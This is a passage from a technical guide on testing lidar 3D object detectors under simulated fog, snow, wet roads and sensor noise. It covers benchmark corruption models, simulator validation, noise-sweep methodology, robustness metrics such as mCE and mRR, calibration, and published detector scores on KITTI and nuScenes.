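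Take fog with a visibility of 50 m. Hahner and colleagues' values are then α = 0.06 per metre, β = 0.046 / 50 = 0.00092 and β₀ = 10⁻⁶ / π, with a pulse 20 nanoseconds wide at half power. If the receiver can see the beam from 1 m onwards, the fog's echo peaks at about 4.7 m and I is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. That makes i_soft roughly i × R² × 10⁻⁵. For objects that had an intensity of 100 in clear air:

| Distance | Echo of the object | Echo of the fog | What the simulator records |
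|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 9.1 | 0.4 | The object, dimmed |
| 30 m | 2.7 | 0.9 | The object, dimmed |
| 40 m | 0.8 | 1.6 | A false point in the fog |
| 50 m | 0.2 | 2.6 | A false point in the fog |

The two are equal at about 36 m. Beyond that distance, the car loses its points, which reappear close to the sensor. The program multiplies the fog's distance by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, so here the points would land between about 2.4 and 9.4 m.

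Real fog produces a similar pattern. In one recorded scene, Hahner and colleagues found many false points on the open side of the road and hardly any on the side where a hill reflected the pulses.

The model wrongly makes i_soft proportional to the intensity i of the object behind the fog, because it uses the same β₀ for every point. Real fog scatters the same amount of light whatever stands behind it. In the simulation, i cancels out of the comparison, so a bright road sign disappears at the same 36 m as a black car. A real sign would remain visible farther away.

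"Heavy fog" also means different things in different benchmarks. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions*, raise α in five steps from 0.005 to 0.06, which lowers visibility from 600 m to 50 m. *Robo3D* instead sets its three levels with β, at 0.008, 0.05 and 0.2, and draws α at random from six values between 0 and 0.06, so its levels don't correspond to particular visibilities. Its lowest β is almost nine times the value in the example. With α at 0.06, objects would disappear beyond about 24 m at the light level and 11 m at the heavy level. One scan in six would get an α of 0, which means fog that reflects light without blocking any.

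### Snow and wet roads

Hahner and colleagues' snow model places snowflakes one by one because each is large enough to block a noticeable part of a beam, whereas fog droplets are so small and numerous that a model can treat them as a continuous haze. For each laser, the snow model places spheres at random over a flat slice of the scene, with sizes and numbers that depend on the snowfall rate. It then calculates what fraction of the beam each flake covers and how much reaches the solid object. It adds up the echoes and keeps the highest peak.

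In the flat slice, a flake 5 mm across and 5 m from the sensor covers a third of the beam, which is 15 mm wide there. The model gives snow a reflectivity of 0.9. By the lidar equation, the flake's echo is about 450 times stronger than that of a surface 50 m away that reflects 10% of the light, and the lidar records the flake. In a round beam, the same flake would cover only a ninth of the area, so the flat slice probably exaggerates the effect of a single flake. But a beam that misses every flake comes back unchanged in the model, as it does in real snow, and this is an important feature to reproduce.

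Hahner and colleagues put typical snowfall at 0 to 2.5 mm per hour. *Robo3D* uses rates of 0.5, 1 and 2.5 mm per hour. Dong and colleagues use five levels, the highest of which is 7.29 mm per hour, almost three times the top of Hahner's range.

Snow often leaves the road wet, and Hahner and colleagues identify wet roads as the main cause of lost points on road surfaces. A film of water reflects some light away from the sensor, as a mirror would. Their wet-road model first finds the ground in the scan and estimates the dry reflectivity of each ground point from its intensity. It then mixes this with the reflectivity of a fully wet surface, giving the wet value a weight equal to the water depth divided by 1.2 mm, up to a maximum of 1. If the new intensity is below the sensor's noise floor, the model deletes the point.

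*Robo3D* follows this method with water depths of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.2 mm. If it also keeps the 1.2 mm divisor, the wet share is 17%, 83% and 100%, so most of the change comes between the first two levels. The model only dims or removes points, but on a real wet road, light that bounces forward can also hit a car and return, and the lidar records a ghost below the road surface.

### What the benchmark effects compute

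The benchmarks use physical models to simulate fog, snow and wet ground. Several of their other effects are named after physical phenomena, but the code only adds random offsets to the points or deletes some of them.

Crosstalk is interference between lidars. A lidar with a range of 200 m detects returns for about 1.3 microseconds after each pulse. If another lidar's pulse arrives 400 nanoseconds into that period, the sensor may record a false point 60 m away along its own ray. The benchmarks instead move existing points in random directions.

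| Effect | What happens on the road | What the benchmark does |
|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk, *Robo3D* | Another lidar's pulse creates a false point on the ray | Adds Gaussian offsets to the position and intensity of a small share of points |
| Crosstalk, Dong and colleagues | Same | Adds 3 m Gaussian offsets to 0.4–2% of points |
| Strong sunlight, Dong and colleagues | Background light hides weak echoes and triggers false ones | Adds 2 m Gaussian offsets to 1–5% of points |
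| Motion blur, *Robo3D* | Vehicles move while the lidar scans | Adds Gaussian offsets to every point, with a standard deviation of 4–10 cm on KITTI |
| Gaussian noise, Dong and colleagues | Measured distances vary from pulse to pulse | Adds Gaussian offsets of 2–10 cm to every point |
| Incomplete echo, *Robo3D* | Dark vehicles reflect too little light | Deletes 75–95% of the points on vehicles of any colour |

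On KITTI, *Robo3D* simulates moderate and heavy motion blur with offsets of 8 and 10 cm, the same operation and sizes as the two highest levels of Gaussian noise in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. In that benchmark, crosstalk and strong sunlight differ only in how many points move and how far.

Real motion blur shifts all of a car's points together in the direction of travel, so independent jitter can't test for the error it causes. A spinning lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, and a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m in that time. But the lidar passes over the rear of a car 20 m away in about 1.4 milliseconds, during which the car moves only 4 cm. The car's shape therefore hardly changes, but its position in the scan depends on when the beam reached it. When Manivasagam and colleagues froze the other vehicles at their positions at the end of each scan, agreement between the real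 and simulated detections dropped from 0.77 to 0.49.

Other labels need checking against the code. For its "beam missing" effect, *Robo3D* lists 48, 32 and 16 as the numbers of beams to drop at the light, moderate and heavy levels. The heavy level would then drop the fewest beams, so these are presumably the numbers of beams that remain.

*Robo3D* and Dong and colleagues both call their altered datasets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, but the first has eight effects at three levels and the second has 27 effects, including camera faults, at five levels. Researchers still report results on these datasets. For example, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses the 27-effect version. Comparing scores therefore requires checking which version each paper used. A good "crosstalk" score is best read as tolerance of a few badly misplaced points.

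### Three ways to build a simulator

The simplest approach is to alter recorded scans, as the fog and snow models do. The streets, vehicles and sensor noise are real, and the labelled boxes still apply. But many datasets store only the pulses that came back. A pulse that went into open sky left no point for the fog model to move, even though real fog would return an echo from that direction. A recorded scan also doesn't show what was behind a car or whether a surface would act as a mirror.

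Intensity is also hard to simulate. The lidar that recorded KITTI adjusts its gain by a method its maker doesn't disclose, so Hahner and colleagues had to choose β₀ by trial and error and rescale the simulated intensities to resemble those in real foggy scans.

The second approach is to build the scene in software and trace every ray. The tester can place the sensor anywhere, follow pulses through several bounces and repeat a dangerous situation as often as needed. The results depend on the quality of the 3D models in the scene. Trees are hard to reconstruct, and few 3D models of cars specify how each material reflects infrared light. When Manivasagam and colleagues replaced vehicles reconstructed from lidar data with models drawn by artists, agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.68.

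LiDARsim combines ray tracing with machine learning. Manivasagam and colleagues drove through several cities, usually passing each place about three times, and merged the scans into 3D maps made of small discs. They also built more than 25,000 vehicle models from recorded scans, filling in the unseen side of each vehicle by mirroring the side the lidar had seen.

Ray tracing in these scenes produced about 10% more points than the real lidar recorded, because every simulated ray that hit a surface produced a return. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict which rays would be lost. It estimates each ray's probability of a return from its range, incidence angle, recorded intensity, surface type and laser number. The simulator then keeps or drops each ray at random according to that probability.

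To see whether this helped, they trained vehicle detectors on simulated scans and tested them on real ones:

| Training data | AP on real scans |
|---|---|
| Simulated, no rays dropped | 69.2 |
| Simulated, random 10% dropped | 69.4 |
| Simulated, network chooses the dropped rays | 71.6 |
| Simulated, exactly the rays that the real lidar lost | 72.3 |
| Real scans | 75.2 |

Dropping the right number of points at random produced almost no gain. The network achieved about three-quarters of the gain that would have come from knowing exactly which rays were missing. This is good evidence that missing returns follow a pattern, and that deleting points uniformly in a test leaves out much of the real effect. The remaining gap of 2.9 points between the last two rows must have other causes, such as errors in the reconstructed shapes.

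LiDARsim's network can remove points but not add them, so it doesn't produce ghosts, fog echoes or interference. It learns from the sensor and conditions in its training data, so a different lidar would probably need new recordings. The vehicle library contained only rigid objects, and LiDARsim left pedestrians, cyclists and weather for later work.

### Comparing simulated points with real ones

The accuracy of a simulator's lidar points and their effect on a detector need separate checks, because accurate points can still cause detection errors and some inaccuracies don't change the detector's output.

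*A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* describes a simple check of the points. The researchers parked a vehicle with a 128-beam lidar and recorded a pedestrian and a car moving away from it. They repeated the scene in CARLA and counted the points on each target in 1 m steps of distance. If r is the real count at some distance and s is the simulated count, the score is

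1 − the average of |s − r| / r

with a minimum of 0. A perfect match scores 1.

| Simulated lidar | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Data-sheet settings, beams evenly spaced | 0.213 | 0.267 |
| 104 beams, evenly spaced over the central zone | 0.558 | 0.656 |
| Real angle of each of the 128 beams | 0.559 | 0.709 |

The first version had the right number of beams and the right field of view, but its point counts were off by more than 70% on average. The real sensor concentrates 104 of its beams in the central 10 degrees, while CARLA spreads all 128 evenly over 40 degrees. Even the best version was off by 29% for the car and 44% for the pedestrian. The experiment used one run for each case, and the simulated pedestrian had a different shape from the real one, so small differences between the scores mean little. A mismatch as large as the first version's is still worth finding before adding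 noise.

The Chamfer distance is a common measure of whether points are in the right places, which a point count doesn't show. It finds each point's nearest neighbour in the other scan and averages the squared distances. It can miss differences in density, because a cluster of extra points close to a real surface adds little to it. Ali and colleagues tested several measures by damaging scans in known ways. One measure, based on a standard method of aligning scans called iterative closest point, didn't change when they added outliers, so it would be useless for checking simulated fog. They preferred a density-aware version of the Chamfer distance, which ranges from 0 for identical scans to 1.

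Ali and colleagues compared real and simulated scans and found an average of 0.63 on that scale. They call this a slight difference in geometry, but the number is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two real scans from the same position would provide one, since they differ only by the sensor's own noise.

### Comparing the detector's reactions

Ali and colleagues also ran a network, which labels every point in a scan, on both sets of scans. Even with corrected intensities, the labels overlapped by only 21% on average across the classes. This should have been an easy case, because the scene had no moving objects and came from scans of the same place.

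Average scores can hide differences between a detector's results on real and simulated scans, so the results need to be compared object by object. For example, if a scene contains three cars, the detector might find the first and second on the real scan, but the first and third on the simulated one. Recall is two-thirds both times, but the two results agree about only one car.

Manivasagam and colleagues added multiple echoes and other real points that their basic simulator lacked. Object-by-object agreement improved from 0.77 to 0.83, and the vehicle's planned positions moved closer to those from the real scans, even though the gap in average precision between real and simulated scans grew from 0.047 to 0.056. Correcting both the missing returns and the misplaced points raised agreement to 0.93. These corrections came directly from the real scans, so they indicate which effects a simulator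 should model, but a simulator without those scans would do worse.

LiDARsim did fairly well on a similar test. A detector trained on real scans found or missed the same vehicles in real and simulated scans 94.7% of the time at an IoU of 0.5, and 86.5% of the time at 0.7. Its AP at 0.7 was 75.2 on real scans and 77.9 on simulated ones, so the simulated scans were slightly too easy.

Simulated weather is harder to validate because nobody can record the same traffic in clear air and in fog at the same moment. Dong and colleagues compared detector scores in simulated rain with scores on real rainy recordings from nuScenes and found them largely consistent, but the real rain had little effect. Three lidar detectors scored 0.5 to 2.8 points lower on rainy recordings than on sunny ones, and their scores in simulated rain were within about half a point of their sunny scores. Unaltered sunny recordings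 would therefore have matched the real rain scores nearly as well as the simulated rain did.

Dense fog is a more demanding test. One of Hahner and colleagues' detectors, trained only in clear weather, had an AP for cars of 77 on real recordings in clear air and 46 in dense fog. If the simulation is realistic, adding fog of the same density to the clear recordings should lower the AP by a similar amount, provided that the traffic is comparable, and it should make the detector miss cars at similar distances. Hahner and colleagues instead trained the detector on simulated fog, which raised its AP in real dense fog to 47. This is weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic, because training on an inaccurate simulation can also help. Recordings of the same street from a parked vehicle, before and during fog, would come closest to a matched pair.

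## Running a noise sweep and reading the accuracy curve

In a noise sweep, the tester runs one fixed detector on the same scans many times, raising the strength of the simulated noise in steps. The accuracy curve plots the detector's scores against the noise strength. Small choices in the procedure can shift the whole curve, and two common summaries of the same results can rank detectors in opposite orders.

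### Freezing the model and placing the noise

The tester first fixes the network's weights, the preprocessing software, and the confidence threshold below which the vehicle ignores a box, since these will stay the same on the road. The tester should choose the threshold using clean scans outside the test set. Choosing a new one at every noise level would overstate the detector's accuracy, because a vehicle could do the same only if it could measure its lidar's noise while driving. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding rip currents in beach videos, sets each model's threshold on validation data and keeps it for the test.

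The tester then chooses where to add the noise. Lidars and vehicle software often filter the points before the detector receives them, for example by discarding isolated ones. Adding noise after this filtering tests only the detector and probably overstates the harm from spurious returns, since the filters would have removed some of them. If the noise is added before filtering, the test covers the filters and the detector together, which is closer to what happens in the vehicle. Public datasets contain only the points that survived the sensor's internal filtering, so a tester who uses them can include only the vehicle software's filters.

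Filters can also reduce accuracy. In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied 25 kinds of corruption to KITTI scans and tried a filter that removes points unusually far from their neighbours. With the filter, the average loss of AP for cars grew from 11.0 to 13.6 points. The filter helped against only one of the 25 corruptions, a scatter of random background points. Deleting random points lowered AP by only 0.7 points without the filter but by 3.5 with it, so the filter probably removes useful points from clean scans too. The clean scans in a sweep should pass through the same filter, or accuracy lost to the filter will look like an effect of the noise.

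### Setting the levels

Severity levels need physical units, and they should run from below the sensor's specified noise to a level at which the detector clearly fails. For the OS2 lidar, the tester could multiply the data-sheet noise (1.1 cm plus 0.075 cm per metre of range) by 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. At 50 m, this adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.4, 4.9, 9.7, 19, 39 and 78 cm. The low levels show whether the detector loses accuracy even with a lidar that meets its specification. If the score has barely dropped at the highest level, the sweep needs higher levels.

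The sweep also needs a run with the noise code switched on and its strength set to zero, which should reproduce the clean score exactly. Li and colleagues found that simulated rain lowered the detectors' AP for cars by 27.1 points at both the lowest and highest levels, and by between 25 and 27 points at the levels in between. They suggest that KITTI contains many points with an intensity of zero, which the rain code handles the same way at every level. A run at zero strength might have shown whether the code alone caused the drop.

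Each noise source needs its own sweep before the tester combines them. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026), which studies object positions that vehicles send each other by radio, is a good example. It raises position noise from 0 to 2 m and rotation noise from 0 to 0.3 radians, each with all other noise off, and then runs combined levels. It justifies the maxima as reflecting common drift in satellite positioning and odometry (estimating position from the vehicle's own movement). *Robo3D* lists the lack of combined corruptions as a limitation of its benchmark.

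### Repeating the test on the same scenes

Noise is random, so each level needs several random seeds. The levels are easier to compare if they share the same draws for each seed, because then only the strength of the noise changes. For each point, the program draws a number z from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one, then adds a range error of z times the standard deviation of the noise at that level. A point that moves 1 cm outward at one level then moves 2 cm outward at a level with twice the noise.

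The random seed usually matters little for independent range noise, because the roughly 100,000 errors in each scan largely average out. It matters more for a bias drawn once per scan. If the score varies noticeably between seeds, the test needs more seeds.

Training is random too, so two separately trained copies of the same network can react differently to noise. A claim that one design is more robust than another therefore needs results from several trained copies of each, but a test of one frozen model doesn't. *RipBench* retrains some of its models with three seeds and reports the spread in their results separately from the uncertainty due to the choice of videos.

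Every noise level should use the same scenes. Otherwise the curve mixes the effect of noise with differences in streets, traffic and sensors. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) tries to separate the effect of snow on lidar detectors from such factors. For one snowy dataset, the researchers tested detectors trained on clear-weather KITTI scans. The other dataset came from a lidar with 32 channels instead of 64, so they first fine-tuned the detectors on half of that dataset. A difference between the two results could come from the snow, the lidar or the extra training.

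### Putting an interval on the result

Frames from the same drive are not independent. A detector that misses a parked van in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 labelled frames from only 150 scenes, or about 40 per scene. If the detector's errors on two frames from the same scene have a correlation of 0.3, then by the earlier formula for correlated errors, the uncertainty is 3.6 times as large as it would be for independent frames. The 6,000 frames then carry about as much information as 470 independent ones.

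The bootstrap, a method of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data, can handle this if the tester resamples whole drives:

1. From the 150 drives, pick 150 at random, allowing repeats. Some drives appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recompute the clean score, the score at each noise level and any summary of the curve from those drives.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

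*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) resampled the 150 nuScenes scenes in this way to compare systems that predict collisions. One system had an AP of 51, with an interval of 41 to 60, and another had an AP of 40, with an interval of 30 to 49. The difference was 10.7 points, with an interval of 4.5 to 17.0, which is entirely above zero even though the two systems' intervals overlap. Some scenes are hard for both systems, and comparing the systems on the same resampled scenes cancels much of that variation.

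When a drive enters the resample, its clean version and all its noisy versions should also enter together, as *SPARC* (2026) does with corrupted images in a study of image search.

If several scenes come from one drive, the drive is the safer unit to resample. A tester can check this by resampling at several levels and comparing the widths of the resulting intervals. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) did this for 27,000 video-prediction trials from 704 videos of 352 actors. Resampling whole videos captured nearly all of the dependence, and resampling actors only widened the intervals.

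These intervals measure only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of drives. They don't widen when the noise model is wrong, and they can't account for failures too rare to appear in the recordings.

### Summarising the curve in one number

Three summaries of the accuracy curve are common. Let A₀ be the model's score without added noise, A₁ to Aₙ its scores at n noise levels, and B₁ to Bₙ a baseline model's scores at the same levels, all out of 100.

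**Relative corruption error (RCE)** is the share of the clean score that the model loses on average:

RCE = (A₀ − average of Aₛ) / A₀

**Mean corruption error (mCE)** compares the model's errors with the baseline's. For each type of noise,

CE = sum of (100 − Aₛ) / sum of (100 − Bₛ)

and mCE is the average of CE over all types. A value below 100% means that the model makes fewer errors than the baseline.

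**Mean resilience rate (mRR)** is the share of the clean score that the model keeps. For each type of noise,

RR = average of Aₛ / A₀

and mRR is again the average over all types.

Dong and colleagues use RCE, and *Robo3D* uses the other two. Li and colleagues also report an "mCE", but they define it as the drop in AP points, so their average of 11 can't be compared with *Robo3D* scores, where 100 means equal to the baseline.

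The results for ModelNet40-E make a convenient example. Alonso and colleagues trained seven classifiers on clean objects and tested them at the three noise levels of their formula. PointNet and PointNet++ work on the points directly, while SimpleView turns them into depth images. These are the percentages of objects that each classified correctly:

| Noise level | PointNet | PointNet++ | SimpleView |
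|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.86 | 91.61 | 85.62 |
| Light | 65.11 | 70.91 | 84.60 |
| Moderate | 53.69 | 52.84 | 80.47 |
| Heavy | 33.79 | 16.21 | 63.01 |

PointNet++ averages (70.91 + 52.84 + 16.21) / 3 = 46.65% under noise. With PointNet as the baseline, its three scores are

RCE = (91.61 − 46.65) / 91.61 = 49%

mCE = (29.09 + 47.16 + 83.79) / (34.89 + 46.31 + 66.21) = 109%

mRR = 46.65 / 91.61 = 51%

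SimpleView's accuracy averages 76.03% under noise, which gives an RCE of 11%, an mCE of 49% and an mRR of 89%. RCE and mRR add up to 100% when they cover the same noise types and levels, so reporting both is redundant. mCE adds information because it depends on how many errors the model makes.

The curves for PointNet++ and SimpleView also cross somewhere between the clean and light noise levels, where Alonso and colleagues took no measurements. PointNet++ is 6 points ahead on clean objects and 14 points behind at the light level. Under heavy noise, it falls from first to last of the seven classifiers. Anyone choosing between the two needs to know how much noise to expect.

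Alonso and colleagues also give no confidence intervals. With 2,468 test objects, sampling error is about 1 to 2 points either way, so the 14-point gap is real for these two trained networks, but PointNet's 0.9-point lead over PointNet++ at the moderate level could be chance. They appear to have tested only one trained copy of each design, and another copy might behave differently.

### Checking the confidence scores

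A model that becomes less accurate under noise is less dangerous if its confidence falls too, because the vehicle can then slow down or rely on other sensors. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of its predictions with a confidence of 70% are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The tester sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its group:

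ECE = sum of (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of predictions in group i, and N is the total.

| Classifier | Clean | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 0.056 | 0.144 | 0.263 | 0.642 |
| SimpleView | 0.080 | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.239 |

Under heavy noise, PointNet++ is right 16% of the time. If it is overconfident in every confidence group, as the published calibration curves suggest, its average confidence is 64 percentage points higher than its accuracy, or 80%. Rejecting every prediction below 50% confidence would still let through more than half of its errors.

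Confidence can also be useful if it only ranks right answers above wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC fell from 0.91 on clean objects to 0.58 under heavy noise for PointNet++, and from 0.87 to 0.72 for SimpleView. It fell to 0.52 for another classifier, PointMLP, whose confidence was then almost useless for spotting errors.

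Longer training generally raised accuracy but worsened calibration, particularly under moderate and heavy noise, so the test record should state which training checkpoint the tester froze. Testers can calculate a detector's calibration the same way, by comparing the confidence of its boxes with the share that match a real object.

### How a curve can mislead

Severity labels such as "light" and "heavy" have no units and can mean different things even within one benchmark. In *Robo3D*, heavy motion blur displaces points with a standard deviation of 10 cm on KITTI and 40 cm on nuScenes, and even light blur on nuScenes uses 20 cm. Yet CenterPoint, the baseline detector, kept 91% of its clean score on nuScenes and only 70% on KITTI.

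*Robo3D* suggests that training on sparser scans makes detectors more tolerant of such noise. nuScenes's looser matching rule is probably part of the reason too.

Noise levels can also overlap. For the ModelNet40-E results above, Alonso and colleagues drew each object's formula coefficients at random from a range set for its level. Some "moderate" objects therefore have more range noise than some "heavy" ones.

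The vertical axis also needs a definition, because AP depends on the order of the boxes. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) follows a convention of computing AP without first sorting the boxes by confidence. The five boxes in the first section's example have an AP of 69 when sorted, but would have 45 in the reverse order.

Averaging over many kinds of corruption is a long-standing practice from image benchmarks. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), for instance, averages over 15 corruptions at five levels each. The average gives every corruption the same weight, however often it occurs on the road.

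On Dong and colleagues' version of KITTI, the voxel detector SECOND averages 70 AP for cars across all lidar corruptions, compared with 65 for PointPillars. Under Gaussian noise alone, PointPillars scores 75 and SECOND scores 65. Someone whose lidar has mainly range noise could therefore pick the wrong detector by relying on the average. SECOND loses only 0.2 points under impulse noise, so adding more corruptions of that kind to the benchmark would raise SECOND's average without making the detector safer.

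PointNet++'s accuracy drops from 53% to 16% between the moderate and heavy noise levels. It might fall sharply just above the moderate level, even though a straight line between the two points on a graph suggests a steady decline.

When Li and colleagues thinned out the lidar points in parts of the scene, AP for cars fell by 5, 7, 9, 15 and 36 points at the five levels. A test at the third level alone would have missed the larger losses at the fourth and fifth. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark for image models, plots its corruption results for detectors only at the third of five levels. Adding levels wherever the score drops sharply helps, as does reporting the noise at which the model falls to 90% and to 50% of its clean score.

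**A high ratio from a poor clean score.** A detector that scores 5 with or without noise has an mRR of 100%. A milder case occurs in *Robo3D*'s nuScenes results. These use the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size and other properties:

| Detector | Clean score | Average score under corruption | mRR | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 43.3 | 33.5 | 77% | 103% |
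| CenterPoint, high resolution | 50.3 | 37.9 | 75% | 96% |

PointPillars has the best mean resilience rate (mRR, the average ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy) of the five detectors, but also the lowest clean score and the worst mean corruption error (mCE). The high-resolution CenterPoint scores higher than PointPillars under seven of the eight corruptions. Printing the raw scores next to any ratio prevents readers from mistaking a high mRR for high accuracy under corruption.

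Average precision (AP) can hide the misses that matter most for safety. Suppose a test set contains 200 pedestrians, ten of them within 15 m of the vehicle. If noise makes the detector miss all ten, pedestrian recall falls by at most five percentage points. Missing ten pedestrians 60 m away could lower recall just as much, although the vehicle would have far more time to detect them later. Dong and colleagues' main KITTI table covers only cars at moderate difficulty, so it doesn't measure pedestrian detection at all.

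AP also doesn't depend on the confidence threshold that the vehicle uses. Suppose noise lowers the confidence of every box by 0.2. The order of the boxes doesn't change, so neither does AP. But if the vehicle discards boxes below 0.5, it loses every pedestrian whose box would have had a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7 without the noise.

AP can also change little when the threshold changes a lot. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.50 removed six of every seven boxes but lowered mAP by only 4.4 points out of 100.

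Chandorkar and colleagues measured AP and confidence separately when they attacked detectors on nuScenes. Deleting points lowered CenterPoint's AP for cars by 15% and its average confidence by 2.5%. Attacking the network's internal features lowered AP by 17% and confidence by 26%. A vehicle with a fixed confidence threshold might respond quite differently to the two attacks.

### Breakdowns to report

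At each noise level, the tester should report recall and the number of false boxes per scan at the deployed threshold, alongside AP, and define each measure. Li and colleagues, for example, define the "missed detection" rate as the share of the detector's boxes that overlap no real object. Most people would call these boxes false detections. Simulated rain lowered this rate from 46% to 39%, so a reader relying on the name would conclude that the detectors missed fewer objects, when in fact recall for cars fell by 25 points.

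It also helps to count new misses separately. These are objects that the detector found in the clean scan but missed under noise. Chandorkar and colleagues exclude objects that the detector missed in the clean scan, so that those misses aren't attributed to the noise.

Four further breakdowns are worth the space:

- *Class.* When Chandorkar and colleagues used an attack that adds points, CenterPoint's AP fell by 4% for cars but by 22% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as a group.
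- *Distance.* *MR-LiDAR* reports results in 20 m bands. With a 32-beam lidar, the average overlap between CenterPoint's boxes and the real cars fell from 83% within 20 m to 41% between 40 and 60 m, even without added noise. Pooling these bands would hide a failure confined to one of them.
- *Number of points on the object.* *AevaScenes* (2026), a long-range lidar dataset, groups its vehicle results in this way. The counts should come from the clean scan, or objects will move between groups as noise removes their points. A false box belongs to no real object and so has no natural group. *AevaScenes* counts it in all of them.
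- *Errors in position, size and heading.* A detector may still find a car under noise but place it half a metre closer to the vehicle's lane.

Each group needs its own confidence interval, because the most important groups are often the smallest. If the test set has only 12 pedestrians within 10 m, one extra miss lowers recall for that group by about 8 percentage points.

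## How much accuracy road-scene detectors lose under noise

Under Gaussian noise of 2 to 10 cm, most lidar detectors lose between 20% and 26% of their AP for cars on KITTI, and about half of their AP for pedestrians. Both the losses and the ranking of the detectors differ on other datasets. Most of these results date from 2022 to 2024, and many of the detectors are older. The results are more useful for learning how detectors fail than for predicting how a current system would score.

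### Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise

Dong and colleagues took detectors trained on ordinary data and tested them on corrupted copies of the KITTI and nuScenes validation scans. They applied all 27 corruptions to nuScenes and 24 to KITTI, which lacks the data for the other three. The published scores are averages over the five severity levels.

For Gaussian and uniform noise, the levels are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cm. For impulse noise, the levels set the share of points that move, which rises from 3.3% to 10%. These are the AP scores for cars at moderate difficulty on KITTI:

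| Detector | Input | No noise | Gaussian | Uniform | Impulse | Share lost to Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Lidar (voxels) | 81.59 | 64.90 | 79.18 | 81.43 | 20% |
| PointPillars | Lidar (pillars) | 78.41 | 74.68 | 77.31 | 78.17 | 5% |
| PointRCNN | Lidar (points) | 80.57 | 61.20 | 76.39 | 79.78 | 24% |
| Part-A² | Lidar (voxels) | 82.45 | 60.73 | 77.77 | 80.80 | 26% |
| PV-RCNN | Lidar (points and voxels) | 84.39 | 65.11 | 81.16 | 82.81 | 23% |
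| 3DSSD | Lidar (points) | 80.03 | 59.14 | 74.91 | 78.28 | 26% |
| EPNet | Lidar and camera | 82.72 | 60.88 | 79.24 | 81.63 | 26% |
| Focals Conv | Lidar and camera | 85.88 | 82.14 | 85.81 | 85.01 | 4% |

The nuScenes scores are mAP over ten classes:

| Detector | Input | No noise | Gaussian | Uniform | Impulse | Share lost to Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Lidar | 27.69 | 19.41 | 25.60 | 26.44 | 30% |
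| SSN | Lidar | 46.65 | 39.16 | 45.00 | 45.58 | 16% |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.28 | 45.79 | 56.12 | 57.67 | 23% |
| FUTR3D | Lidar and camera | 64.17 | 58.94 | 63.21 | 63.43 | 8% |
| TransFusion | Lidar and camera | 66.38 | 55.10 | 64.72 | 65.51 | 17% |
| BEVFusion | Lidar and camera | 68.45 | 60.64 | 66.81 | 67.54 | 11% |

Uniform noise looks much milder than Gaussian noise partly because of how noise levels are stated. If "10 cm" is the limit of the uniform noise, its standard deviation is only 5.8 cm.

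Impulse noise hardly lowers accuracy here, probably because at least 90% of the points stay where they were. The benchmark's appendix lists how many points move but not how far, so these scores don't show that detectors tolerate large outliers. The "crosstalk" corruption, with its 3 m offsets, is a better test. SECOND lost 1.4 AP points to it, while 3DSSD lost 33.5. 3DSSD processes only a sample of the points to save time, and its sampling tends to select points far from those already chosen, so stray points may crowd out real ones.

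Much of the accuracy lost under Gaussian noise comes from noise on points outside the objects. When Dong and colleagues added the same noise only to points inside the labelled boxes, SECOND scored 72.3 instead of 64.9, and Part-A² scored 77.4 instead of 60.7. Noise on the road and other surroundings therefore accounts for most of Part-A²'s loss. Real range noise may reduce accuracy less than these scores suggest, because it shifts points only along the laser ray, while noise in all three coordinates makes a distant road look far rougher.

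Detectors lose much more accuracy on pedestrians than on cars. Under Gaussian noise, AP for pedestrians on KITTI fell from 51 to 25 for SECOND, from 54 to 26 for both PointRCNN and PV-RCNN, and from 51 to 40 for PointPillars. A 10 cm error is a large fraction of a pedestrian's width, and a pedestrian has fewer lidar points than a car at the same distance.

### Why the rankings change

Among the lidar-only detectors, PointPillars loses the smallest share of its score under Gaussian noise on KITTI and the largest share on nuScenes. Several differences between the two tests could contribute to this reversal.

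- *The competitors.* PointPillars is the only lidar-only detector in both lists. It beat five detectors on KITTI and lost to two others on nuScenes.
- *The clean score.* PointPillars lost 8.3 mAP points on nuScenes, fewer than CenterPoint's 13.5. The loss looks large as a percentage because PointPillars started at only 27.7.
- *The classes.* The KITTI figures cover cars, while the nuScenes average includes pedestrians and other small objects. PointPillars lost 22% of its AP for pedestrians on KITTI, which is closer to its 30% loss on nuScenes. But it also lost the least of the four detectors tested on pedestrians, so the classes help to explain the size of its loss and not its rank.
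- *The matching rule.* nuScenes matches boxes more loosely than KITTI, which should make the losses smaller, yet PointPillars' loss was larger. The rule can't be the main cause, although it could still change the order of detectors that differ in how precisely they place their boxes.

The sensors differ too, with 64 beams on KITTI and 32 on nuScenes, and so do the trained copies of PointPillars.

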